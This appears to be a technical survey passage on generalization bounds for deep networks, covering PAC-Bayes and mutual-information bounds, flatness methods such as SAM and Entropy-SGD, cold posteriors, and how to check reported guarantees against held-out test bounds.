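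More virtual noise hides more information but moves the imaginary weights further from the real ones. In a quadratic valley whose curvatures sum to 100, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight raises the loss by 0.005, while a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it by 0.5. Flat minima tolerate more virtual noise, so they can have smaller bounds. The bound of Neu and colleagues holds for all noise distributions at once, so the user can choose the best one without rerunning SGD.

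*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) explains that when the noise levels are fixed in advance, such bounds depend on the flatness at the end of training, how much the gradient changes under perturbation along the path, and how far minibatch gradients deviate from the gradient on new data. In general, this deviation includes bias as well as random variation, because after the first pass through the data the weights depend on the examples that SGD reuses. The gradients on those examples may therefore differ from the gradients on new examples even on average.

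The thesis *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) instead develops bounds based on the information in the network's predictions, which can be much less than the information in its weights. If a network labels both examples in every pair correctly, its predicted labels contain no information about the coin flips, even if the exact weights identify the whole training set. This approach needs no noise, but it requires knowing the network's predictions on examples outside the training set.

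### Learning that cannot hide its training set

An accurate learner may have to retain a lot of information even on a simple convex problem. Suppose each example is a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a distribution with mean zero, and the task is to estimate that mean. The average of $n = 1{,}000$ examples has a squared distance of about 0.001 from the true mean, whatever $d$ is.

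However, the inner product of a training example with the average is about $1/n = 0.001$, while for a new example it is zero on average, with fluctuations of about $1/\sqrt{nd}$, or 0.0001 for $d = 100{,}000$. The training examples are therefore easy to identify from the average, so CMI is near its maximum and the simple bound is vacuous, even though the estimate is accurate. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each coordinate would obscure the difference, but summed over all coordinates it would raise the squared error from 0.001 to about 0.1.

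A different learner could do better on this particular example by always answering zero, but Roi Livni proved a more general result in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023). In stochastic convex optimization, the loss is convex with a bounded slope and the aim is low risk on new data. SGD can achieve this with a number of examples that does not depend on $d$. Livni showed that for any sufficiently accurate algorithm, there are problems on which its mutual information must grow with $d$. In high enough dimensions, Xu and Raginsky's bound is then vacuous even though the algorithm generalizes. The proof builds on privacy attacks that detect whether an example was in a data set.

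Mahdi Haghifam and co-workers proved a related limitation for gradient descent in 2023. Bounds based on mutual information, CMI or PAC-Bayes theory cannot reproduce the best possible error rates in this convex setting. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights in the analysis does not solve the problem, because noise that hides enough information also changes the loss too much.

These results prove that the bounds can be loose on worst-case problems where learning succeeds. They don't imply that a network trained on natural images must retain as much information. Every direction matters equally in the mean-estimation example, but a trained network has many flat directions in which noise barely increases the loss. It is still an open question how much information about the training set a large network's weights could lose without reducing its accuracy.

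## Whether noise and flatness lower test error

Noise raises test error if it increases training error by more than it narrows the generalization gap. In the MNIST experiments of Harel and colleagues, the strongest noise more than halved the gap but raised test error from 2.3% to 11.6%. The bounds in the previous sections limit only the gap, so experiments are needed to show whether a method lowers test error.

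Methods that seek flat regions or train with weak weight noise have had modest results. They often lower test error on images. In language-model pretraining, the best-known flatness method slightly raised the test loss, and some others lowered it by a few hundredths of a nat. These methods also change other parts of training, so the gains are hard to attribute to noise or flatness.

### Later tests of Entropy-SGD

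The 2016 experiments found no clear advantage for Entropy-SGD on images. Pittorino and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer networks and added Replicated-SGD, which approximates the same objective without an inner loop. It trains $y$ copies of the network, $w^1,\dots,w^y$, and pulls them towards their mean $\bar w$ by minimizing

$$\sum_{a=1}^y \hat R(w^a) + \frac\gamma2\sum_{a=1}^y\|w^a-\bar w\|^2.$$

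The connection comes from sampling $w$ from a density proportional to $e^{yF_\gamma(w)}$, which concentrates on points of high local entropy. When $y$ is a whole number, $e^{yF_\gamma(w)}$ is a product of $y$ local-entropy integrals, each over its own copy $w^a$ near $w$. Integrating over $w$ leaves a joint density over the $y$ copies. Its energy is the sum above, which pulls each copy toward their mean.

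Both methods use scoping. In Replicated-SGD, $\gamma$ grows by a factor of 10,000 during training, so the copies first explore separately and later collapse onto one point. Pittorino and colleagues had no automatic rule for Entropy-SGD's schedule and tuned it by hand. The table gives test errors in percent. The methods in the first three columns make the same number of passes through the data. In the last column, each of three copies makes as many passes as SGD.

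| Data and network | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated-SGD | Replicated-SGD, triple compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 16.5 ± 0.2 | 14.7 ± 0.3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 14.9 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.1 ± 0.3 | 12.1 ± 0.3 | 12.4 ± 0.3 | 11.8 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.4 ± 0.1 | 6.2 ± 0.1 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 5.3 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 2.1 ± 0.2 | – | 2.2 ± 0.1 | 1.8 |
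| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 13.8 ± 0.1 | – | 13.5 ± 0.1 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5 | 20.1 ± 0.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 45.2 ± 1.2 | 41.7 ± 1 | 41.5 ± 0.3 | 39.2 ± 0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 41.4 ± 0.3 | 38.6 ± 0.4 | 39.8 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 0.3 |

At equal compute, Entropy-SGD beat SGD in all six comparisons. The gains were large where SGD did poorly, but only a few tenths of a point on the stronger baselines. Pittorino and colleagues did not try to get the best possible results from any method. For example, they trained PyramidNet for 300 epochs, while earlier work had used 1,800.

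They measured flatness in two ways. The first, normalized local entropy, is the logarithm of a fraction, divided by the number of weights, where the fraction is the share of nearby weight space with training error no higher than at $w$. The second, local energy, is the average rise in training error when Gaussian noise changes every weight in proportion to its size. For a network with 9 hidden units trained on 500 clothing images, they could calculate local entropy with an approximate message-passing method. Over 50 restarts, the algorithms ranked in the same order by local entropy, local energy and test error. For large networks they could calculate only local energy, and by that measure too, both entropic methods ended in flatter regions than SGD.

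These results make flatness a plausible cause of the lower test error, but they provide little evidence about injected noise, because Replicated-SGD injects none and Entropy-SGD again used very little. Averaging over several sets of weights may account for much of the improvement.

On ResNet-18, Entropy-SGD had a lower test error than SGD even though its final training loss was 0.01, twice that of SGD, so lower training loss does not explain the improvement. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a survey of optimizers, presents higher training loss with lower test error as the general pattern, but in the 2016 experiments Entropy-SGD had the lower training loss.

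### Sharpness-aware minimization

The most widely used method for finding flat regions is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and co-workers introduced in 2020. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} \hat R(w+e).$$

To first order, the worst perturbation points along the gradient. SAM therefore computes the gradient at $w$, takes a step of length $\rho$ uphill, computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original $w$. It adds no random noise, and each update takes about twice as much computation as an SGD update.

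Foret and co-workers motivated SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average training loss under Gaussian noise in the weights. In $d$ dimensions, nearly all noise vectors of standard deviation $\sigma$ have a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the maximum training loss over a slightly larger ball is at least this average, apart from a small correction. Applying the bound to the unperturbed network also requires assuming that noise does not lower its risk.

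This motivation does not explain SAM's success. The theorem already holds with the average loss over perturbations, and replacing that average with the maximum only loosens the bound. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, the worst perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\rho^2/2$ times the largest curvature, while a random one raises it on average by $\rho^2/2$ times the mean curvature. The mean is far smaller than the largest when most directions are flat.

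The bound is also vacuous at the radii that people use. For $\rho = 0.05$ and 471,000 weights, the matching noise has a standard deviation of 0.00007 per weight. Against a prior with standard deviation 0.05, a posterior this narrow has a KL divergence of about 2.8 million nats, or roughly 50 nats for each of 55,000 training images. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion argued in 2022 that the PAC-Bayes and flat-minima explanations are both incomplete.

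SAM may still work because it finds flat regions, even if no bound proves this. Testing that idea requires a definition of flatness that reflects a property of the function the network computes.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks described earlier, which changes the weights but not the function, to show that the usual definitions fail this requirement.

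Take a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive $u$, the squared loss is $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $uv = 1$. At such a point the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1\\ 1 & u^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $u^2+v^2$. For $u = v = 1$ the larger curvature is 2. For $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$ it is 100.01. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error, yet one minimum is fifty times as sharp as the other.

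Local entropy has the same defect because its Gaussian has equal width in every direction. By the quadratic formula from the section on Entropy-SGD, with $\gamma = 1$ and a large $\beta$, the local entropy of the unbalanced network is lower by

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{100.01+1}{2+1} \approx 1.76.$$

A larger rescaling factor lowers flatness without limit. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise doesn't remove this dependence on rescaling. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 on both weights, the average loss is 0.0025 for the balanced network and 0.125 for the unbalanced one.

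The KL divergence partly answers the objection. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that reparameterization changes flatness but not the KL divergence. Suppose the posterior is centred at $(1, 1)$ with standard deviation 0.05 on each weight, and the prior is centred at zero with standard deviation 1. The divergence is then 6.0 nats. Rescaling the posterior along with the weights moves its centre to $(10, 0.1)$ and changes its standard deviations to 0.5 and 0.005. The rescaled posterior samples the same functions, so its average loss is still 0.0025. If we rescale the prior too, the divergence is still 6.0 nats.

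In practice the prior stays fixed, and the divergence then rises to 55.1 nats. The PAC-Bayes bound remains valid for both posteriors but is much looser for the second. A user can report the smaller value, and Rouchouse and colleagues used this fact to search for the best rescaling. Rescaling therefore cannot invalidate a PAC-Bayes bound, but it can make flatness meaningless as a property of the function.

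Other researchers have designed flatness measures that don't change under the symmetry. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one. The local energy of Pittorino and colleagues is another, since it uses noise proportional to each weight, which rescales with the weight. In the example above, 5% noise on both weights gives an average loss of 0.0025 for either network. However, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) notes that measures with the same invariance can still differ in how well they correlate with generalization.

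Ordinary training also rarely reaches the extreme cases. In the example, $u^2$ and $v^2$ both change at the rate $-2uv(uv-1)$ under gradient descent with very small steps, so $u^2 - v^2$ stays constant and a network that starts balanced stays balanced. The objection shows that flatness can't define good generalization, but flatness could still be correlated with test error among the networks that training finds.

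### Does flatness predict test error?

Yiding Jiang and co-workers examined this correlation in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared over 40 candidate measures. Measures based on flatness and PAC-Bayes bounds were among the best predictors of the generalization gap, ahead of many based on the size of the weights. Pittorino and colleagues cite this as their main evidence for local energy.

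Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and co-workers objected to averaging over so many settings in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). A measure can have a good average correlation and still predict the wrong direction when, say, only the network's width changes. They looked at the worst cases as well as the average and found that no measure predicted reliably across all settings.

Even if flatness reliably predicted low test error, that would not show that making a network flatter lowers its test error. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) tested interventions by training image classifiers with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation, using ten matched pairs of starting weights and data orders. The table includes two sharpness measures, the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness, which are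 designed to be unaffected by rescaling between layers. Higher values of both mean a sharper minimum.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

SAM improved accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation and by 2.2 points with it, and the improved networks were sharper by both measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. In a two-circle classification task, moving the classes closer together increased sharpness, although every network classified the test data perfectly.

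Overconfidence may be a simpler explanation for part of the table. For a two-class network that gives the correct label probability $p$, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the output is $p(1-p)$. This falls from 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$ to 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$, so a network can look a hundred times flatter just by becoming more confident about the training examples. The unregularized network may have low sharpness for this reason, since it fitted all its training images and had the worst calibration of the four, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy least well. Either way, these experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM works by lowering overall curvature, though SAM may still flatten the few directions that matter most.

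### Variational training at scale

Variational training optimizes a distribution over weights, as PAC-Bayes-SGD does, but usually to improve predictions, and it was long impractical for large networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained networks of up to 773 million weights with an optimizer called IVON. It minimizes the linear objective of PAC-Bayes-SGD at $\beta = n$, again over Gaussians with independent weights. At each step, IVON draws one set of weights from $Q$, computes the gradient there and updates the mean. Multiplying the same gradient by the noise gives an estimate of each weight's curvature $h_i$, and IVON sets the variance to $1/[n(h_i+\delta)]$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay. This is the balance formula from the section on PAC-Bayes-SGD. Because IVON needs only one gradient per step, it takes about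 as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models.

On GPT-2 models trained on 49 billion tokens of web text, IVON lowered validation perplexity from 18.1 to 17.9 at 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 at 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 at 773 million. The last difference is 0.03 nats per token. The table below gives test accuracy on images.

| Data and network | AdamW | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, average of 64 draws |
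|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 76.6% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 47.3% | 61.4% | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% |

SGD is the fairer comparison because AdamW overfitted badly on the two smaller data sets. IVON's advantage over SGD is about one point or less, and most of it remains on ImageNet and TinyImageNet when predictions use the mean weights without noise. Averaging predictions over random draws of the weights mainly improves calibration. On ImageNet, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 2.2 percentage points with averaging and 3.5 without.

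Shen and colleagues suggest that the noise helps by steering training towards flat minima, and cite a proof that SAM optimizes a relaxed version of the variational objective. But unlike AdamW and SGD, IVON also scales its steps by an estimate of curvature, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

The results for fine-tuning are weaker. When fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, which has 440 million weights, IVON did slightly better than AdamW on most of eight language tasks. However, previously published AdamW scores for the same model match or exceed IVON's on all eight, though Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores.

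### Cold posteriors

Bayesian neural networks allow a more direct test of how much noise is best. Raising the Bayesian posterior density to the power $1/T$ gives a posterior at temperature $T$. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is a Gibbs posterior with $\beta = n/T$ and the prior also raised to the power $1/T$. If the model is correct, the right temperature under Bayesian theory is $T = 1$.

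Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posterior carefully and found that networks at $T = 1$ predicted systematically worse than a single network trained by SGD. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature far below 1 improved the predictions significantly, which is called the cold-posterior effect. A temperature below 1 means a $\beta$ above $n$, where the second-law bound on Langevin training is useless, so the noise level that gives the best predictions can be too low for that guarantee.

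Researchers have offered several explanations:

- **Data augmentation.** Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance and sometimes harmful. They attribute the effect largely to augmentation. Later work by Seth Nabarro and co-workers found that it can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way.
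- **Clean labels.** Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors expect far more label noise than MNIST or CIFAR contains. At $T = 0.1$ the likelihood counts each label as if ten independent annotators had agreed on it, which may be closer to the truth for such data.
- **Underfitting.** *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior at $T = 1$ underfits. Cooling then helps because it lets the network fit the training data better.
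- **Approximate sampling.** A poor approximation to the posterior can add the wrong kind of noise, and cooling can compensate.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with four families of priors, several approximation methods and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The results depended on the approximation method and hardly at all on the prior. Gaussians with independent weights, the kind that PAC-Bayes-SGD and IVON use, showed a pronounced cold-posterior effect, while a Gaussian fitted around an ordinary trained network gave varying results.

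They used no data augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. But their priors were all simple, so a prior designed for the architecture might still make a difference. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on validation data before working on the prior.

### Flatness in language models

In language-model pretraining, noise can do little to narrow the gap between training and test loss. If a model sees each batch of text only once, its loss on that batch before the update already estimates its loss on new text. Any benefit from noise has to come from better optimization or from learning a better function.

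Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained language models under these conditions. Ordinary SAM did slightly worse than AdamW at most sizes, despite using twice as much compute per step. They trace this to the link between confidence and curvature. SAM can reduce sharpness by changing the function or just by changing the confidence of the outputs. Both contributed about equally to the reduction in their image models, but the change in confidence accounted for most of it in language models.

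Their remedy, Functional-SAM, uses the perturbed weights only to calculate how the outputs depend on the weights. It takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs from the original weights. They also add preconditioning, which scales the perturbation the way AdamW scales its steps. The table gives results for a model with 23.9 million weights, excluding embeddings.

| Method | Test loss | Largest curvature | Sum of curvatures |
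|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| SAM with preconditioning | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM with preconditioning | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had by far the lowest maximum curvature and the highest test loss. With 1.2 billion weights, preconditioned Functional-SAM reached a loss of 2.61, compared with 2.63 for AdamW. Both ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW used about half the computation and might have closed the gap with longer training.

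Minibatch noise involves a similar compromise. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 and 170 million weights with different batch sizes. Small batches, which make the gradient noisier, led to wider low-loss regions, while large batches led to deeper ones. They recommend starting with small batches and increasing the size late in training. Scoping in Entropy-SGD likewise favors wide regions first and low loss later.

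Flatness has a clearer benefit when the weights change after pretraining. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the original data rises by about $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, so lower curvature in that direction means less forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* on models with 20 to 150 million weights. SAM gave similar or worse pretraining loss than AdamW but less forgetting. Fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on code raised its loss on the original kind of text by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW, at the same loss on code.

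They then used SAM on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, but only for a final 50 billion tokens of pretraining. Its average benchmark score was 42.9, against 43.2 with the standard optimizer. The SAM model lost 31% less benchmark performance than the standard one after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and 40% less after compression to 4 bits per weight. SAM showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on music data, according to the paper's conclusion.

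In the smaller models, a higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting and the damage from compression, and it did not require a second gradient. Compression did the least damage at a rate ten times the one that minimized pretraining loss.

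## Checking a reported guarantee

A correctly derived bound may not apply to the network someone wants to use. A reader can do the first checks below using only the paper, but the last requires retraining the network.

1. Which predictor does the bound cover? It may be a stochastic network, one random draw, a compressed network or a surrogate. The check fails if the reported accuracy belongs to a different predictor. In the PAC-Bayes-SGD results, the test error of 1.8% belongs to the SGD network, while the bound of 16.1% belongs to a stochastic network with a test error of 3.4%.
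2. Which loss does it cover? Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divide their capped cross-entropy by ln 100,000, so a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of exactly 0.2. A paper that presents a bound of 0.2 on this loss as an error rate of 20% has failed the check.
3. Did the prior or any setting depend on the data in the bound? The posterior may, but a choice that affects the prior has to add a term. In the compression bounds of Lamb and colleagues, recording which of $K$ configurations the user chose takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so 1,000 configurations add about 7 nats. A tuned prior with no such term is a sign of failure, and so is a prior trained on half the data in a formula that still divides by all of $n$.
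4. Does the bound count sampling error? The training error of a stochastic network is an estimate from a finite number of draws. If the paper gives neither the number of draws nor a failure probability for them, it has probably used the raw estimate. With 100 draws instead of 150,000, the correction that Dziugaite and Roy used would raise their certificate from 16.1% to about 30%.
5. Does it assume convergence or calibration? Entropy-SGLD's bounds need the first and the calibrated Langevin bounds need the second. A flat loss curve offered as proof of convergence is a warning sign, and a measured test error above the bound is a much stronger one.
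6. Does the bound become vacuous on random labels? For two balanced classes it should be at least 0.5. A lower value almost certainly means a coding error, a false assumption or a prior that has seen the labels.

Passing the random-label check is weak evidence, because any sufficiently loose bound passes. The calibrated Langevin bounds pass by construction.

### From the stochastic network to the deployed one

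Most people deploy one fixed network, often the one at the posterior mean. A bound on the average error of networks drawn from the posterior does not cover it. Suppose a network with one weight $w$ is always wrong when $|w| < 1$ and always right otherwise. Under a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the average error is only 8%, but the network at the mean is always wrong. In trained networks, noise usually increases the error, so the mean network is probably better than the average, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Dziugaite and Roy left the error of the mean network as an open problem in 2017.

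Certifying a fixed network takes the least computation if the network is drawn from the posterior once and kept. The single-draw theorem replaces the KL divergence with the log ratio of posterior to prior density at the drawn weights. For Gaussians with independent weights, this ratio has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ across draws, provided no weight has a larger variance under the posterior than under the prior. For a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, this limit is about 101 nats. With the same training error, a draw two standard deviations above the average would raise the certificate only from 16.1% to about 16.5%. Drawing 100 networks and keeping the best adds another 4.6 nats.

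The theorem requires a random draw of the weights, so the deployed network must keep its noise and the user can't substitute the mean weights. For Langevin training, the single-draw bound needs a limit on the largest log ratio between the actual distribution and the Gibbs posterior. Maurer and colleagues know of no process with a useful limit of this kind. Their alternative works only if the KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior is exponentially small in $n$.

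A majority vote over the posterior is another deterministic predictor. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the networks are wrong there, so the vote's error is at most twice the networks' average error, or $2R(Q)$. Voting often improves accuracy, but the certificate doubles from 16.1% to 32.2%, and each prediction requires running many networks.

To certify the mean network, one can take the stochastic network's certificate and add a bound on the difference between the two networks' errors. The rate at which they disagree on unlabelled data provides this bound, as it did for Bazinet and colleagues' surrogates. If they disagreed on 3% of 10,000 new images, the mean network's certificate would be about 20%, much better than the factor of two would give.

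Margins make the step without any new data. An example's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose the noise always changes the margin by less than $\gamma/2$. Whenever the mean network is wrong, its margin is at most zero, so every noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$. Whenever a noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$, the mean network's margin is below $\gamma$. Write $R_{\gamma}$ for the probability of a margin below $\gamma$ and $\hat R_\gamma$ for the same fraction on the training set. Then

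$$R(w) \le R_{\gamma/2}(Q) \le \hat R_{\gamma/2}(Q) + \text{PAC-Bayes term} \le \hat R_{\gamma}(w) + \text{PAC-Bayes term}.$$

The noise must be harmless on every input, so the posterior has to be very narrow, which makes its KL divergence large. Depth makes this worse, because each layer can amplify the noise and the proofs multiply the worst-case amplification across layers. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, evaluated a bound of this type on five-layer MNIST networks trained with a batch size of one. With $n$ training examples, the bound grew roughly as $n^{0.68}$, while the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. Doubling the training set raised the bound by about 60% and lowered the test error by about 26%. The bound behaved better with larger batches.

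### The held-out alternative

Setting aside some labelled data avoids most of these problems. The predictor is fixed before the test, so the bound needs no prior and no KL divergence between distributions over weights. With $m$ test examples and an observed error of $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(q\;\middle|\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

Dziugaite and Roy's stochastic network has an error of 3.4% on 10,000 test images, which gives an upper bound of 3.9% on its true error. Their PAC-Bayes bound, at the same 96.5% confidence, is 16.1%. The ordinary SGD network has a test error of 1.8%, which gives an upper bound of 2.2%.

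The PAC-Bayes bound and a bound from testing on $m$ new images invert the same function, so at equal observed error they are equally tight when $\ln(1/\delta)/m$ equals $c$, the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes theorem. For the 16.1% certificate, $c$ is 0.094, so $m$ is about 36. That certificate, computed from 55,000 training images, is therefore about as tight as a bound from testing on 36 new ones.

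Priors trained on part of the data narrow the gap but rarely close it. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared 14 published certificates of this kind with the bounds they would have got by using the remaining data as a plain test set. The test bound was tighter in 13 cases. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it was 1.20% and the certificate 1.55%. On a spam data set, the figures were 9.4% and 14.0%. The exception was a data set called Electricity, with a test bound of 22.9% and a certificate of 22.3%. The comparison uses 60,000 as the number of training images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, but correcting this would not change which bound is tighter. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than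 estimates from a train-test split.

Reusing a test set weakens its guarantee, however. Choosing the best of 1,000 models on the same 10,000 images adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats and raises the 3.9% bound to about 4.3%. This calculation assumes that someone listed all 1,000 models beforehand. Researchers have developed their methods on MNIST for decades, and nobody can count the choices that its test results influenced. Dziugaite and Roy note that this history probably biases even test-set bounds.

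Holding data out also leaves less for training. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid this by training extra networks. They split the training set into five parts, train a network on four of them and evaluate it on the fifth. The deployed network is trained on all five parts, and its error is at most that of the four-part network plus the rate at which the two disagree on unlabelled images. For a ResNet-50, this bounded the error at 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

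Göring and colleagues bound the four-part network's error indirectly. They classify each held-out image by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer, then add this classifier's error to its disagreement with the network. Testing the network directly on the same labelled images would never give a larger bound, but the extra step is useful for diagnosis because it separates the quality of the representation from that of the final layer.

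### When a training-set certificate is worth having

The usual argument for certifying a model on its training data is that labels are scarce, but the model's code has to be very short for this to help. Lamb and colleagues' 80-bit adapters take 91 bits, or 63 nats, once the code also records its own length. The confidence term brings the total to about 70 nats. At 95% confidence, the resulting bound is as tight as one from holding out a little over 4% of the examples, if the observed error is the same.

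With 1,000 labelled examples and an observed error of 10%, the training-set certificate bounds the true error at about 25%, while a test on 100 held-out examples bounds it at about 19%. The certificate is preferable only if training without those 100 examples would make the judge noticeably worse, or if the user can hold out fewer than about 43. Most networks have a KL divergence in the thousands, which makes the test set needed to match the certificate far smaller.

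Model selection is a less demanding use of a guarantee. The bounds don't have to be tight, but they do have to rank the models in the same order as their true errors. They mostly did in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, but not across Dziugaite and Roy's architectures.

The remaining reason is to explain why the network generalizes, which a test bound can't do because it depends only on the observed error and the number of test examples.

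### Does a tight bound explain generalization?

Nagarajan and Kolter hold that a bound must do more than be small to explain generalization. It should apply to the network that SGD finds, without modification. It should also vary with width and depth as the real error does, grow with the share of random labels, and shrink with more data at the same rate as the error. They knew of no bound that met all these conditions.

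They then constructed a problem in which a family of bounds must fail. Each input has a small signal part, which determines the label $y = \pm1$, and a large part of Gaussian noise. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step on each training example. On a new input, the signal contributes $4y$ to the output. If there are 1,000 noise coordinates for every training example, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.

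On a training input, the classifier has also memorized that input's own noise, which contributes another $32y$ to the output. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the output becomes about $4y - 32y = -28y$, so the classifier misclassifies every altered example. The altered training set is exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform-convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. It therefore can't exclude all the altered sets, and must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. This is true even if the bound covers only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have a tiny test error.

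Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new data set, even though its test error kept falling with more training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter extended the result to PAC-Bayes bounds for deterministic networks. In the linear problem, a bound that adds terms for the effect of the noise can't fall much below 0.22, and one that uses margins stays near 1. The result does not rule out certificates for stochastic or compressed networks. Noise and compression may remove the memorized part, but then the certificate doesn't explain why the original network generalizes despite it. The theorem also concerns a specially built problem, and they acknowledge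 that explicit regularization could change the outcome.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still explain part of why such a classifier generalizes if one applies it to a surrogate $Q$. On average over training sets, the gap of the learned network $w$ splits into

$$R(w)-\hat R(w) = [R(w)-R(Q)] + [R(Q)-\hat R(Q)] + [\hat R(Q)-\hat R(w)].$$

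The surrogate has a higher training error but belongs to a class whose generalization gap is uniformly small. In a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training set was enough to produce such a surrogate. In linear regression, the surrogate was the predictor that would result from fitting the same inputs with noiseless labels.

The surrogate argument is a good response to the claim that uniform convergence cannot help explain generalization. It is less useful as a certificate, because constructing the surrogate may require knowing the noise, and $R(w) - R(Q)$ depends on the unknown data distribution. That difference needs a separate explanation.

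Picard-Weibel and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to stochastic networks. For a fixed prior, the smallest value of most PAC-Bayes bounds depends only on how training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. The linear bound's minimum, for example, depends on the architecture and the data only through the prior average of $e^{-\beta\hat R(w)}$. A small bound therefore means the prior already gave enough probability to networks that fit the training set. They conclude that such bounds show that a network generalizes without explaining why, especially when the prior's centre comes from training on part of the data.

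They also calculate that, to certify an error of 1.5% on 60,000 examples with the additive linear bound, the prior must give a probability of at least about $5\times10^{-12}$ to networks with a training error below roughly 1.65%. A prior that divides the images into 20 equal clusters, each containing a single class, and labels each cluster at random with one of ten classes will label every image correctly with probability $10^{-20}$, which is too low.

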